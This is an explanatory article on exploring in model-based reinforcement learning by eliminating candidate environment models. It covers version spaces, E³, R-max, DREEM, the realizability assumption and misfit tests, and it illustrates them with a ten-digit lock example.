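# Exploring by eliminating candidate environment models in model-based reinforcement learning

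## Exploration, environment models and version spaces

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with agents that learn by acting. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. At the start it does not know how its environment responds to its actions, so it has to explore, which means taking some actions to learn about the environment rather than to collect reward. How fast it learns depends a good deal on how it chooses these actions.

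An agent can choose how to explore by eliminating candidate models of the environment. It starts with a set of candidates, each a complete account of how the environment might respond, and looks for a course of action on which they make different predictions. It follows that course in the real environment and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. Once the remaining candidates agree about everything that affects reward, the agent stops exploring and plans with any one of them. This can take very few trials compared with the number of candidates, but it can also take an enormous amount of computation, which limits the exact form of the method to small sets of candidates.

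### The episodic Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the episodic version by a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon H, transition probabilities P, and a reward function r. At each step, the agent observes the current state s, chooses an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities P(· | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step, not on how the agent got there. Each run, called an episode or trajectory, ends after H steps, and the environment resets.

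A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random and possibly depending on the step. Its value is the total reward it earns on average over an episode:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H].

If the agent knew P and r, finding the best policy would be arithmetic. It would start at the last step, where the best action is simply the one with the highest reward, and work backwards. At step h, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected worth of the state it leads to:

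Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q_{h+1}(s′, a′),

and the best action is the one with the largest Q_h. This is planning. It needs no contact with the environment at all, only the probabilities.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities. A model-based learner estimates them from its experience and then plans as if the estimate were right. A model-free learner such as Q-learning skips the estimate and learns the values of actions directly. Chen and colleagues note that a learned model uses more memory and computing time but can be reused for a new task without new data. They also assume the reward function is known, which is mostly a convenience and leaves only the transitions to learn. Here, a candidate model is a complete hypothesis about the transitions that gives a distribution over next states for every state and action. The model class, M, is the set of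 all candidates the agent starts with.

There is a theoretical case for learning models and not only values. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs a family of at most 2^H environments in which a model-based algorithm finds a near-best policy in a number of episodes polynomial in H. Suppose a model-free algorithm is one that receives information about a state only through the scores its candidate value functions or policies assign to it. With far fewer than 2^H episodes, any such algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance, on some member of the family, of returning a policy that falls short of the best by more than half of the maximum possible reward. As Sun and colleagues point out, the model-based algorithm relies on a stronger assumption, because requiring its class of models to contain the true environment is more demanding than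 requiring a class of value functions to contain the best one.

### A lock with ten steps

A lock has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a secret code of ten digits. An episode is ten presses. Each correct press moves the lock to its next position, while a wrong press sends it to a dead state, where it stays until the next episode. The agent can see both kinds of move. Ten correct presses open the lock and earn a reward of 1, which is the only reward.

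An agent that presses at random opens the lock with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. There is a 37 percent chance that it fails in all of the first 1,024 episodes. Half the episodes fail on the first press, and only one in 32 gets past the first five. Rewards give the agent no guidance before it succeeds, because 1,023 of the 1,024 possible press sequences earn zero. With a twenty-step lock, the average wait is more than a million episodes.

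The main goal of exploration theory is to rule out this kind of growth. An algorithm is provably efficient if, for any error ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of episodes it needs, called its sample complexity, must also be polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. The size of the problem includes the horizon, the number of actions and a measure of the environment's complexity. Much of the research is about finding the right measure of complexity.

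A polynomial bound on the number of episodes can still be large. For problems with few states, Chen and colleagues use an algorithm whose total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes is about √(SAH³K), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls to ε after about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their setting allows the transitions to change from step to step, so the lock needs only two states, live and dead. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 400,000 episodes for a ten-step lock, far more than random pressing needs. For a thirty-step lock it gives about 11 million, while random pressing needs more than a billion. Guarantees of this type describe how the number of episodes grows in the worst case, and they are poor forecasts of the number needed on one easy problem.

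Elimination does much better on the lock. Each of the 1,024 codes is one candidate model, because a code determines what every press does at every position. Suppose the true code is 0110100110, and the agent follows the digits it has determined and presses 0 wherever it has no evidence.

In episode 1 the agent presses 0 and the lock stays live. This eliminates the 512 codes that begin with 1, which all predicted the dead state. The agent presses 0 again and the lock dies, which eliminates the 256 codes that begin with 00. The other eight presses of the episode eliminate nothing, because every candidate predicts that a dead lock stays dead. The 256 codes that begin with 01 remain.

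Before episode 2, the agent can work out without touching the lock which policies are worth running. A policy that opens with 1 would teach it nothing, because all 256 surviving codes predict immediate death. If a policy opens with 0, 1, half of the surviving codes predict death at the third press and half predict survival. The agent presses 0, 1, 0 and the lock dies at the third press, so the third digit is 1 and 128 codes are left.

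In episode 3 it presses 0, 1, 1 and then 0, which turns out right, and then another 0, which does not. That settles two digits in one go. The whole run looks like this:

| Episode | Presses until the lock dies or opens | Result | Digits settled | Codes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | dies at step 2 | 2 | 256 |
| 2 | 010 | dies at step 3 | 3 | 128 |
| 3 | 01100 | dies at step 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 01101000 | dies at step 8 | 8 | 4 |
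| 5 | 011010010 | dies at step 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 0110100110 | opens | 10 | 1 |

Every exploratory episode enters all the known digits and then makes at least one new press, which reveals the correct digit whether it succeeds or fails. Ten exploratory episodes are therefore always enough. Exploration takes all ten if every guess is wrong, and five and a half on average if all codes are equally likely.

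The saving comes from using the list of codes to decide what to press. An agent that kept and updated the same list but pressed at random would have to get nine presses right by luck before it could learn the tenth digit, which happens on average once in 512 episodes. The saving also depends on the lock showing its dead state at once. If a mistake stayed hidden until the tenth press, each failed episode would rule out only one code, and elimination would be little better than guessing.

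### The loop

*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) gives the procedure in a general form that applies to the lock and many other problems. The version space is the set of candidate models not yet discarded.

1. Start with the whole model class M as the version space.
2. Search for the policy on which two surviving models differ most in the states they predict.
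3. If even that policy produces hardly any disagreement, stop. Pick any surviving model, compute the best policy for it, and return that policy.
4. Otherwise run the policy in the real environment for n episodes.
5. Discard the models whose predictions fit the new data badly, and go back to step 2.

Only step 4 uses real episodes. Step 2 is done entirely by computation, however long that takes, and Henaff identifies this as the key to the method's data efficiency.

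In the lock, n is 1 because a press always has the same effect, so one result is enough to contradict a code. Most environments are noisy. If a model gives some event a probability of 0.3, a single episode can't rule the model out, whether or not the event occurs. The agent therefore needs many episodes per round and a statistical test with a threshold to decide which models fit badly.

The agent can stop while several models survive and pick any of them, provided the survivors predict nearly the same states under every policy. They then assign nearly the same value to every policy, so if the true environment is among them, the best policy for any one of them is close to the best policy in reality. Two codes were left after episode 5, and the agent was right to continue because they differ on the tenth press, which decides the reward. If they had differed only in what a dead lock does, it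 could have stopped.

The proofs depend on two assumptions. First, the true environment must be in M at the start. Otherwise, the agent may eliminate every model, or be left with models that agree with each other but are all wrong. Second, the agent must be able to carry out the searches in steps 2 and 3 exactly.

### Where the method comes from

The term "version space" comes from Mitchell (1977). *Version Spaces* describes a program that learned rules from examples. The program kept a representation of all the rules consistent with the examples so far and removed those that conflicted with each new one. Mitchell applied it in Meta-DENDRAL, a system that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

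Later work in learning theory bounded the number of mistakes a learner makes when it eliminates hypotheses this way. In the halving algorithm, whose name goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), a learner answers a sequence of yes-or-no questions and learns the right answer after each. It predicts by majority vote among the hypotheses that have been right every time. When the vote is wrong, at least half of those hypotheses were wrong, and the learner discards them. So if one of N hypotheses is always right, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is ten for 1,024 hypotheses. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture slides, *Online Learning*, apply this bound to a learner whose hypotheses are all the Python programs shorter than b bits, which makes at most b mistakes. The drawback, also given in the slides, is that the running time grows with the number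 of hypotheses rather than its logarithm.

In halving, the learner is given its questions, but a reinforcement learner has to act to reach the states where it can learn something new. For example, it can't find out what the tenth button does without first getting past the first nine. It therefore needs a plan for reaching states it knows little about. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes Explicit Explore or Exploit (E³), the first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for this in general Markov decision processes.

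The E³ agent explores without resets and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. In an unfamiliar state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits the state becomes "known", meaning that the observed transition frequencies are close to the true probabilities. The agent then builds a partial model from the known states, in which every transition out of them leads to a single absorbing state. It computes two plans on this model, one that maximizes reward without leaving the known states and one that maximizes the probability of reaching the absorbing state.

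Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these plans is always good. They split the best policy's expected return over T steps in the real environment into the part earned on runs that stay among known states and the part earned on runs that leave. If no policy confined to the known states comes within α of the best return, the runs that leave must contribute at least α. No run can return more than some maximum G, so the best policy must leave with probability at least α/G, and the agent can find a policy that leaves at least that often. The agent can therefore either do nearly as well as possible already or reach an unknown state fairly quickly, and it can reach unknown states only so many times before they are all known.

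*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses a single plan both to explore and to earn reward. The agent starts with a fictitious model in which every action in every state leads to the maximum reward. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that entry with the observed frequencies. It always follows the best plan for its current model. This plan is good where the model is accurate, and elsewhere the inflated rewards lead the agent to try actions whose effects it has yet to learn. Designers of learning algorithms had used such optimism for years, and a well-known survey listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques". Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that their algorithm achieves near-optimal reward in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states.

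Both algorithms would handle the ten-step lock easily. The lock has about a dozen states, and an agent that knows presses always have the same effect could try each button at each position in at most about twenty episodes. Elimination needs only ten because all its hypotheses have exactly one correct button at each position, so if one button fails, the other must be correct.

Suppose the lock also has a panel of thirty lamps that flicker at random after every press. The state is everything the agent sees, so each position of the lock now corresponds to more than a billion states. An agent that counts visits will almost never see the same state twice, so no state becomes known, and a guarantee polynomial in the number of states is useless. Even without the lamps, the visits required per state in the analysis of E³ grow with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states means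 sixteen times as many visits to each. Kearns and Singh leave very large state spaces to future work. The lamps make no difference to how many episodes the eliminating agent needs. There are still 1,024 candidate codes, each now predicting the position of the lock and thirty coin flips, and ten episodes are still enough.

An early fix was to let nearby states share data. Metric-E³, by Kakade, Kearns and Langford, assumes a measure of distance between states and replaces the number of states with a covering number, roughly the number of small regions needed to cover them all. Henaff objects that covering numbers can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The example with thirty lamps has thirty dimensions. Sun and colleagues went further and dropped the reliance on small tables of states. They worked with a general class of models, eliminated those that failed a test, and explored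 optimistically by running the policy that looks best under the most favourable surviving model.

Henaff returned to E³'s explicit choice between exploring and exploiting, but based it on the surviving models instead of the known states. The new algorithm explores by looking for a policy on which the surviving models disagree, rather than one that reaches an unknown state. It exploits when those models no longer disagree, whereas E³ exploits when the known region is good enough. The version with a proof is called DREEM, for "DisagReement-led Elimination of Environment Models". Its bound on the number of episodes does not contain the number of states and depends on the number of candidate models only through the logarithm, so the agent can start with a very large set without needing too many episodes.

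## Choosing the set of candidate models

The set of candidates, called the model class M, usually has to be large, because every guarantee about the final policy assumes that M contains the true environment M*. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability and write it as M* ∈ M.

### Where the argument needs the truth

The agent estimates each model's misfit, which is the average error of its predictions, and discards the model if the estimate exceeds a threshold φ. The true model has a misfit of zero, but noise can make the estimate larger. If the agent runs enough episodes in each round to estimate every misfit to within φ, the true model's estimate is at most φ, so the agent never discards it.

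If the true model is among the candidates and survives elimination, the agent can trust any prediction on which all the surviving models agree. The optimistic algorithm of Sun and colleagues also relies on the true model surviving. The highest value that any surviving model predicts is then at least as high as the best value achievable in the real environment. So if the policy predicted to reach that value actually earns about that much, no other policy can do much better.

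Discarding models needs no such assumption. Henaff proves that if two models disagree by more than α about the states a policy reaches, at least one of them has a misfit above α/(4AH) on the states the policy actually visits, where A is the number of actions. This is because two predictions that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. So even if no candidate is accurate, the agent has good reason to discard the models it rejects, but no reason to believe the ones it keeps.

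### What a larger class costs

The agent judges all its candidates on the same data, and each extra candidate gives noise one more chance to mislead it. Suppose a test averages n independent measurements between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average for one model misses its true value by more than φ with probability at most 2e^(−2nφ²). For |M| models, the probability that at least one average misses is at most |M| times as large. If the designer accepts a failure probability of δ, the test needs

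n = ln(2|M|/δ) / (2φ²)

measurements. With φ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 530 for a thousand models, 880 for a million and 1,570 for a trillion. DREEM also searches over a class of policies, which must contain the best policy for every candidate model, and its bound contains the logarithm of the number of policies as well.

The formula gives the amount of data needed for one round of testing. The number of rounds depends on the environment and can matter far more. A ten-step lock that gives no sign of a wrong press until the last one can take 1,023 episodes, although it has only 1,024 codes. The total amount of data needed grows with log |M| only in environments where a few rounds are enough.

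Most useful classes are infinite, because their models contain probabilities that can take any value from 0 to 1. If L such numbers specify a model, a designer can round each of them to a grid with spacing α. This leaves at most (1/α)^L models, and every model in the class lies within α of one of them. The number of models needed to come this close to the whole class is called its covering number. Its logarithm here is at most L·ln(1/α), which grows in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of digits kept. Sun and colleagues prove that a test that is accurate for every grid model is nearly as accurate for the models in between, and they choose α so that rounding takes up at most half of the tolerance φ. The covering number in Metric-E³ weakens the bound much more, because it enters the bound directly and not through its logarithm.

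Some classes have no convenient list of parameters. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) introduces OLIVE, an algorithm that eliminates candidate value functions instead of models. For such classes, the paper replaces the count with combinatorial dimensions, which measure how many different patterns a class of functions can fit.

### Factored processes

The parameter count L therefore decides whether a class is affordable, and in a plain table of transitions it explodes. A factored Markov decision process avoids this with an assumption about what influences what. Its state is a list of d variables, each taking a value from a small set O. The next value of variable i depends only on the action, the step and a few of the current variables, called its parents:

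P(x′ | x, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(x′[i] | x[parents of i], a, h).

With K actions and H steps, variable i needs a table of H·K·|O|^(1+pᵢ) numbers, where pᵢ is the number of its parents, and L is the sum over all variables. If each variable depended on the whole state, the exponent would be 1 + d. If the next values also depended on each other, the process would need H·K·|O|^(2d) numbers. Take a machine with on/off components, four actions, ten steps and two parents for each component:

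| Components | Two parents each | Each depends on the whole state | No structure at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,400 | 1.7 billion | 44 trillion |
| 40 | 12,800 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

Doubling the number of components doubles the factored count and roughly squares the others. Sun and colleagues take as their model class all processes with a given parent structure and a known reward function. They prove that a variant of their algorithm finds a near-best policy in about d²L³HK²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. The rank, which controls the number of rounds, does not appear separately because L limits it. For the twenty-component machine and ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 10¹⁸ episodes. The growth is polynomial, but the sample sizes that the proof prescribes are too large for anyone to run the algorithm.

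The designer must also know who the parents are. Leaving a real parent out of the list takes the truth out of the class.

### Models against value functions

Sun and colleagues also use a family of factored processes to separate model-based from model-free learners. The state has d = H − 2 variables, all starting at 0. At step i the agent chooses −1 or +1, and variable i takes that value. Each environment has its own secret sequence of d choices. At the last transition, each variable that matches its entry in the secret sequence keeps its value, and the others become 2. The reward is 1 if the final state contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

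Suppose d = 4, the secret is (+1, −1, −1, +1), and the agent plays +1 four times. The final state is (+1, 2, 2, +1). An agent with the list of candidate models infers the secret from this state and collects the reward in the next episode.

A model-free learner sees the state only as a list of scores, one for each candidate value function and action. Every candidate value function gives a final state the score 1 if it contains no 2 and 0 otherwise, so (+1, 2, 2, +1) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both appear as a row of zeros. The scores before the last step don't depend on the secret. The learner therefore finds out that it failed but not where, and it has to try the 2^(H−2) sequences more or less one at a time. To prove this, Sun and colleagues build a matching family in which any wrong sequence ends in all 2s. No algorithm can learn that family quickly, and a learner that sees only scores behaves identically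 on both families, so it can't learn the original family quickly either.

The result depends on which value functions the learner has. The proof uses the smallest class that is certain to contain the correct one. Adding the optimal value functions for a few simple extra rewards, such as "1 unless variable i is 2", lets the learner work out every variable from the scores, which makes the problem easy. In environments with few states, the class can include every possible value function, so the scores always identify the state and the theorem does not apply.

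Assuming that the candidates include the true model is stronger than assuming that a set of value functions includes the best one, because planning can compute the best value function from the true model, but the model can't be recovered from the value function. In the lock with thirty flickering lamps, suppose one lamp has burnt out, while every candidate has it flickering. All 1,024 candidates are wrong about that lamp on every press, and a test of the whole next state soon rejects them all, including the one with the right code. The value function for the right code is still correct, because it depends only on the position of the lock.

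However, a true model can be much easier to write down than its value function. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment whose state is a string of n bits. Each action flips two bits, and the reward comes at the all-zero string. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the transitions. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is even, so the reward can be reached only from strings with an even number of 1s. The best value function therefore depends on whether that number is even, which no polynomial-size circuit of fixed depth can compute. In simulated robot tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that neural networks had consistently lower error when approximating transitions and rewards than when approximating the best value function. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and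 Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes that the model is generally simplest, followed by the best policy and then the best value function. This order can't hold everywhere because, as Li (2025) points out in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a simple policy may be best in an environment with very complicated dynamics. The burnt-out lamp is a small example.

### When the truth is missing

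Suppose the ten-step lock without lamps, with the code 0110100110, has a fault that none of the 1,024 candidates describes. Its third position has jammed, and pressing either button there kills the lock. Episodes 1 and 2 go as before and leave the 128 codes that begin with 011. In episode 3 the agent presses 0, 1, 1. All 128 codes predict that the lock stays live, but it dies, so the version space is now empty. This failure is useful because it tells the agent for certain that its assumptions were wrong.

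The damage is greater when the candidates omit something that the agent then has no reason to look for. Suppose the lock has a hatch that no candidate includes, and pressing 1 twice at the start springs it. The lock then stays open, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on the second press and on each of the remaining eight, for a total of 9. The agent's first press is 0, and the lock stays live, so the agent discards every code that begins with 1. All the remaining codes now predict that a first press of 1 kills the lock for the rest of the episode. Because they agree about every policy that starts with 1, the agent never has a reason to try one. It opens the lock in episode 6, as before, with one code left that explains everything it has observed. It then stops exploring and returns a policy with a total reward of 1. An agent pressing buttons at random would have sprung the hatch in about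 one episode in four.

An empty version space therefore shows that the candidate set did not contain the true model, but a surviving model may still be wrong about places the agent never visited. Henaff notes this risk in the practical version of the algorithm, which keeps only a few models that might all be wrong in the same unexplored region. In the exact version, only realizability rules it out, and Li notes that realizability is hard to verify in practice.

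### Wider classes and mixtures of models

The obvious remedy is to add the missing possibilities. If the designer suspects a hatch that opens on some pair of first presses, there are four possible hatches, or none, so the 1,024 candidates become 5,120. The remaining candidates now make different predictions about a first press of 1, so the agent tries it, and a few extra episodes are enough to find the hatch or rule it out. If the hatch might instead open on any one sequence of ten presses, there are about a million candidates. The logarithm of the number of candidates only doubles, but the agent may have to try about a thousand sequences, because each failure rules out only one. A wider class therefore requires few extra episodes if a few policies can reveal how the new candidates differ.

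Mixtures give a more economical way to widen a class. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, start with K imperfect simulators and treat as a candidate any weighted average of them. The weights can vary with the state and action:

P_W(· | s, a) = Σₖ [W φ(s, a)]ₖ · Pₖ(· | s, a).

Here φ(s, a) is a known list of d features (unrelated to the threshold φ), and W is a matrix of unknown weights. For example, a robot might have one simulator that is accurate on carpet and another that is accurate on tile, with features that indicate the type of floor. Some choice of W then combines the two simulators into a model that is accurate on both floors. The agent eliminates possible values of W instead of single models, ruling out some with each batch of episodes. The number of episodes is about d³K²H²/ε² and does not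 depend on the number of states or actions.

The designer still has to supply the right features. Modi and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can't choose them itself from a list of N candidates without using many samples. Their example is a tree of two-way choices with 2^H final branches. One simulator gives a reward of 1 on every branch, and the other gives 0. Each candidate feature map singles out one branch where the first simulator can apply, with the second applying everywhere else. Once the agent knows the right map, the problem is tiny, with d = K = 2. But only one branch actually gives a reward, and the agent has to visit nearly all of them to find it. The number of samples therefore grows in proportion to N, rather than the log N a designer would hope for.

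The difficulty remains even when the maps are ordered from coarse to fine, with each refining the one before. Suppose the coarse map lumps all branches together and the fine one separates them, and every branch gives a reward half the time, except that one might do so slightly more often. The agent should stop early if the coarse map is right and search all the branches if the fine one is right. Telling the two cases apart takes about 2^H/ε² episodes.

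Modi and colleagues get around this by telling the agent the value of the best policy. The agent can then try finer and finer maps until it reaches that value, and how much it must explore depends mainly on the simplest map that works. The agent at the lock with the hatch would not have settled for 1 if it had known that the best policy was worth 9.

### Learning without realizability

Another response is to loosen the test so that the best candidate survives even if none is exactly right. Modi and colleagues let θ be the error of the best mixture in the state and action where it does worst, counting both transitions and rewards. They add Hθ to the elimination threshold, and the final policy may fall short of the best by up to ε + (3√(dK) + 2)Hθ. With four simulators, constant weights, ten steps and θ = 0.01, the θ term comes to 0.8, when the total reward can't exceed 1. By their account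 0.2 of this is unavoidable. The agent also has to know θ in advance. Because θ measures the worst case over all states, the bound becomes vacuous in the hatch example, where the candidates are as wrong as a model can be, but only for a couple of presses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes this objection to the whole approach, since realistic approximations tend to be good in some regions and to break down outside them.

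Even a uniformly small model error can make learning inefficient. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study environments whose transitions and rewards are approximately linear in d features. If the approximation error is of order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps per episode, the agent may need a number of episodes exponential in H, even if it knows the transitions exactly and only has to learn the rewards. For ten steps and a thousand features, √(H/d) is 0.1. A reply, *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), cites an analysis in which learning is efficient if the linear model is accurate enough, so the difficulty arises only when the error exceeds a threshold.

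Below that threshold, the error still limits the guarantees. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) bounds an agent's total shortfall against the best policy. When the function class is slightly wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to the number of episodes, so the guaranteed average shortfall never reaches zero, even with more data. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies agents that are penalized for deviating from a reference policy. It finds that existing guarantees for this setting don't extend to misspecified classes, and proves new ones with explicit terms for the error.

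Agnostic learning drops the assumption entirely and seeks only the best policy in a given class Π. It works well in supervised learning, where the number of examples needed grows with log |Π|, but in reinforcement learning the worst case requires far more samples. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, construct partially observed environments with only 2H hidden states in which any algorithm needs on the order of K^H/ε² episodes to match the best of K^H policies. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives a general lower bound of min(A^H, |Π|, SA)/ε² samples, where S is the number of states, and this holds even for a learner that can sample any state and action. Li observes that simple methods, such as trying every policy in turn, nearly achieve this bound.

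The agent can recover some of the loss if it has more than ordinary episodes to learn from. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) assumes a supply of states and actions like those a near-best policy would visit, for example from an expert's demonstrations. The learned policy is then near-best as long as some model in the class fits such data well, even if no model is exactly true. One demonstration by someone who knew about the hatch would have given the agent the data it lacked. The ability to return to any state already seen helps less. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that agnostic learning remains intractable with this ability alone, even when Π contains the best policy. The paper's positive result also requires a good distribution of starting states, and it covers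 only environments in which each observation reveals which of a few hidden states produced it.

Appel and Kosoy weaken the assumption by letting a model assign each policy a set of possible distributions over outcomes. A model is true if the environment's actual distribution is always in the set. A household robot's model could then contain precise predictions about cups and doors, but only bounds on what people might do. A policy's value under a model is its average reward in the worst case the set allows, and the agent aims to do about as well as the best worst-case value under any true model. For environments with S states and A actions, they bound the total shortfall over T episodes by about H√(S³AT), although their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

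For the lock with the hatch, a candidate of this kind could predict that 0110100110 opens the lock and allow anything after other presses. That candidate is true whether or not there is a hatch. It guarantees the agent a reward of 1 per episode in the long run, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other 8 unless some candidate in the class describes the hatch.

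## Testing models against data and setting the threshold

With few states, the agent can test a model by counting. If it has pressed the same button 1,000 times in the same state and the lock stayed live 800 times, a model that predicted 90 percent is almost certainly wrong. But in the lock with thirty flickering lamps, the agent almost never sees the same state twice. A candidate model gives a probability to every lamp pattern that might follow a press, but the agent sees only one of them, so it has no frequency to compare with the prediction.

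The agent can still pool transitions from different states. For each transition, it computes a number whose average it could predict if the model were right, and over many transitions the noise averages out. This number can be the value of a test function, as in the algorithms of Henaff and of Sun and colleagues, or the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome.

### Misfit

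Henaff defines the misfit of a model M under a policy π at step h as

W(π, M, h) = E[ ‖P_M(· | s, a) − P\*(· | s, a)‖ ],

where P\* is the real environment and the double bars stand for total variation distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which runs from 0 to 2. The agent follows π in the real environment to reach the state s just before step h, then takes a random action a. The random action checks M's predictions for every action in the states that π visits, including actions π would not choose. It also disturbs the rest of the episode, so the agent needs a separate batch of episodes for each step it tests.

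Suppose M has the first three digits of the lock right and the fourth wrong. If a policy enters the three correct digits, M predicts the opposite of what happens at the fourth press, whichever button the agent presses, so its misfit there is 2. If the policy presses the first three buttons at random, the lock is still live at the fourth press only one time in eight, so the misfit is 0.25. If the policy starts with a wrong digit, the lock is dead by the fourth press, M correctly predicts that it stays dead, and the misfit is 0.

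The definition contains P\*, which the agent doesn't know, so it has to estimate the misfit with test functions. A test function f(s, a, s′) gives each transition a score between −1 and 1. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in average score that any such function can produce between them. The function that achieves it scores +1 wherever the first distribution gives the higher probability and −1 elsewhere. A distance of this form is called an integral probability metric, and using a smaller class of functions can make it less sensitive to differences between the distributions.

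For any one function, a single transition is enough to produce a useful number:

z = E_M[ f(s, a, s′) ] − f(s, a, observed s′).

The agent gets the first term from the model without using real episodes, for instance by generating many next states. The second term is one observation. On average, z equals the gap between the model and reality as f measures it, so the agent can add up z values from a thousand different states.

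One obstacle remains. The misfit uses the best test function for each state separately and then averages over states, and to find the best function for one state the agent would have to know the real distribution there. Henaff shows that the maximum can move outside the average:

E[ max_f g(f, s, a) ] = max_f E[ g(f, s, a) ],

where g is the gap for function f after action a in state s. The right side can't exceed the left, because no single function does better in any state than the best function for that state. But f takes the state and action as inputs, so one function can copy the best choice for the first state when it is in the first state, the best choice for the second when it is in the second, and so on. This patchwork still stays between −1 and 1, and it achieves the left side. The agent can therefore average z over its data for each function and take the largest average as its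 estimate of the misfit.

### Which test functions to use

If the agent took the maximum over every possible function, the test could not distinguish the true model from the others. With the lamps, the agent could choose the function that scores −1 on exactly the transitions it has observed and +1 on all others. The true model gives each observed lamp pattern a probability of about one in a billion, so the function's expected score under that model is almost +1. The observed score is −1 every time. The estimated misfit is therefore close to 2 for the true model and for every other model.

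However, a small finite set of functions gives exactly the same misfits as the full class. For each combination of policy, model and step, it contains the function that attains the maximum and that function's negative. Henaff's proof uses this set. But each maximizing function scores +1 where a candidate gives a higher probability than the real environment does, so an agent could only write the set down if it already knew how the candidates differ from the real environment.

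Sun and colleagues get around this by adapting the Scheffé estimator, a method from density estimation. The agent builds its test functions using only the candidate models. Each pair of models gives one function, which scores +1 where the first model gives the higher probability and −1 elsewhere. If the true model is among the candidates, each wrong model is paired with it, and that pair's function is the one that best separates them. The agent doesn't need to know which pair that is. It fixes the set of functions before collecting any data, so they can't adapt to noise. If the true model isn't among the candidates, the best function may be missing too, and the test can then underestimate how wrong a model is.

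The construction of Sun and colleagues works for any class of bounded functions and produces at most 2|M|³H test functions. For total variation, one function for each ordered pair of models is enough, because the best function in a state does not depend on how often a policy visits that state. A thousand models then give about a million functions, which take a lot of computation but add little to the amount of data needed.

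The data requirement again follows from adding up small chances of error (a union bound), now over every pair of a model and a test function. With n transitions, a failure probability of δ and a policy class Π, Henaff's bound on the error of every estimated misfit at one step is

4L/(3n) + 4√(2L/n), where L = ln(2 |M| |Π| H / δ).

With 1,000 models, 1,000 policies, ten steps and δ = 0.05, L is 19.8, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 64,000 transitions. With a million models, it takes about 86,000. Halving the error takes four times as much data. The proof uses loose constants, so fewer transitions may be enough.

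### The threshold, and why the truth survives

Suppose an agent discards a model when its estimated misfit exceeds the threshold φ. If every estimate is within φ of the actual misfit, the agent never discards the true model, whose misfit is zero. It discards any model whose misfit is above 2φ at some step, because the estimate is then above φ. It may keep or discard a model whose largest misfit is between 0 and 2φ.

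The estimates have to be accurate in every round, because the agent cannot recover the true model once it has eliminated it. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the allowed failure probability among the rounds, which puts the number of rounds inside the logarithm along with the number of models. The agent also tests the models on new data in each round. It used the earlier data to choose its current policy, so that data is no longer an unbiased sample for judging models under that policy. If the true model is among the initial candidates and the estimates are accurate in every round, it is never eliminated.

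The threshold also has to be small enough that the agent discards the inaccurate models exploration reveals. If two surviving models disagree by more than α about a policy, at least one of them must have a misfit above α/(4AH). If 2φ were larger than this, the agent could run the policy, discard neither model, and keep choosing the same policy forever because it still produced the most disagreement. Henaff sets φ even lower, by a factor that depends on the misfit rank, so that every round makes significant progress.

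### Witnessed misfit

The test that Sun and colleagues originally define is pickier about which actions it checks. The witnessed misfit involves two candidates. One of them, M, supplies the policy that brings the agent to a state. The other, M′, is on trial, and it has to predict the reward and the next state for the action that its own best policy would take there:

W(M, M′, h) = max over f in F of E[ average of f under M′ − average of f in reality ].

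The name comes from the fact that M′ can pass for the truth until some other model's policy leads to states that expose it.

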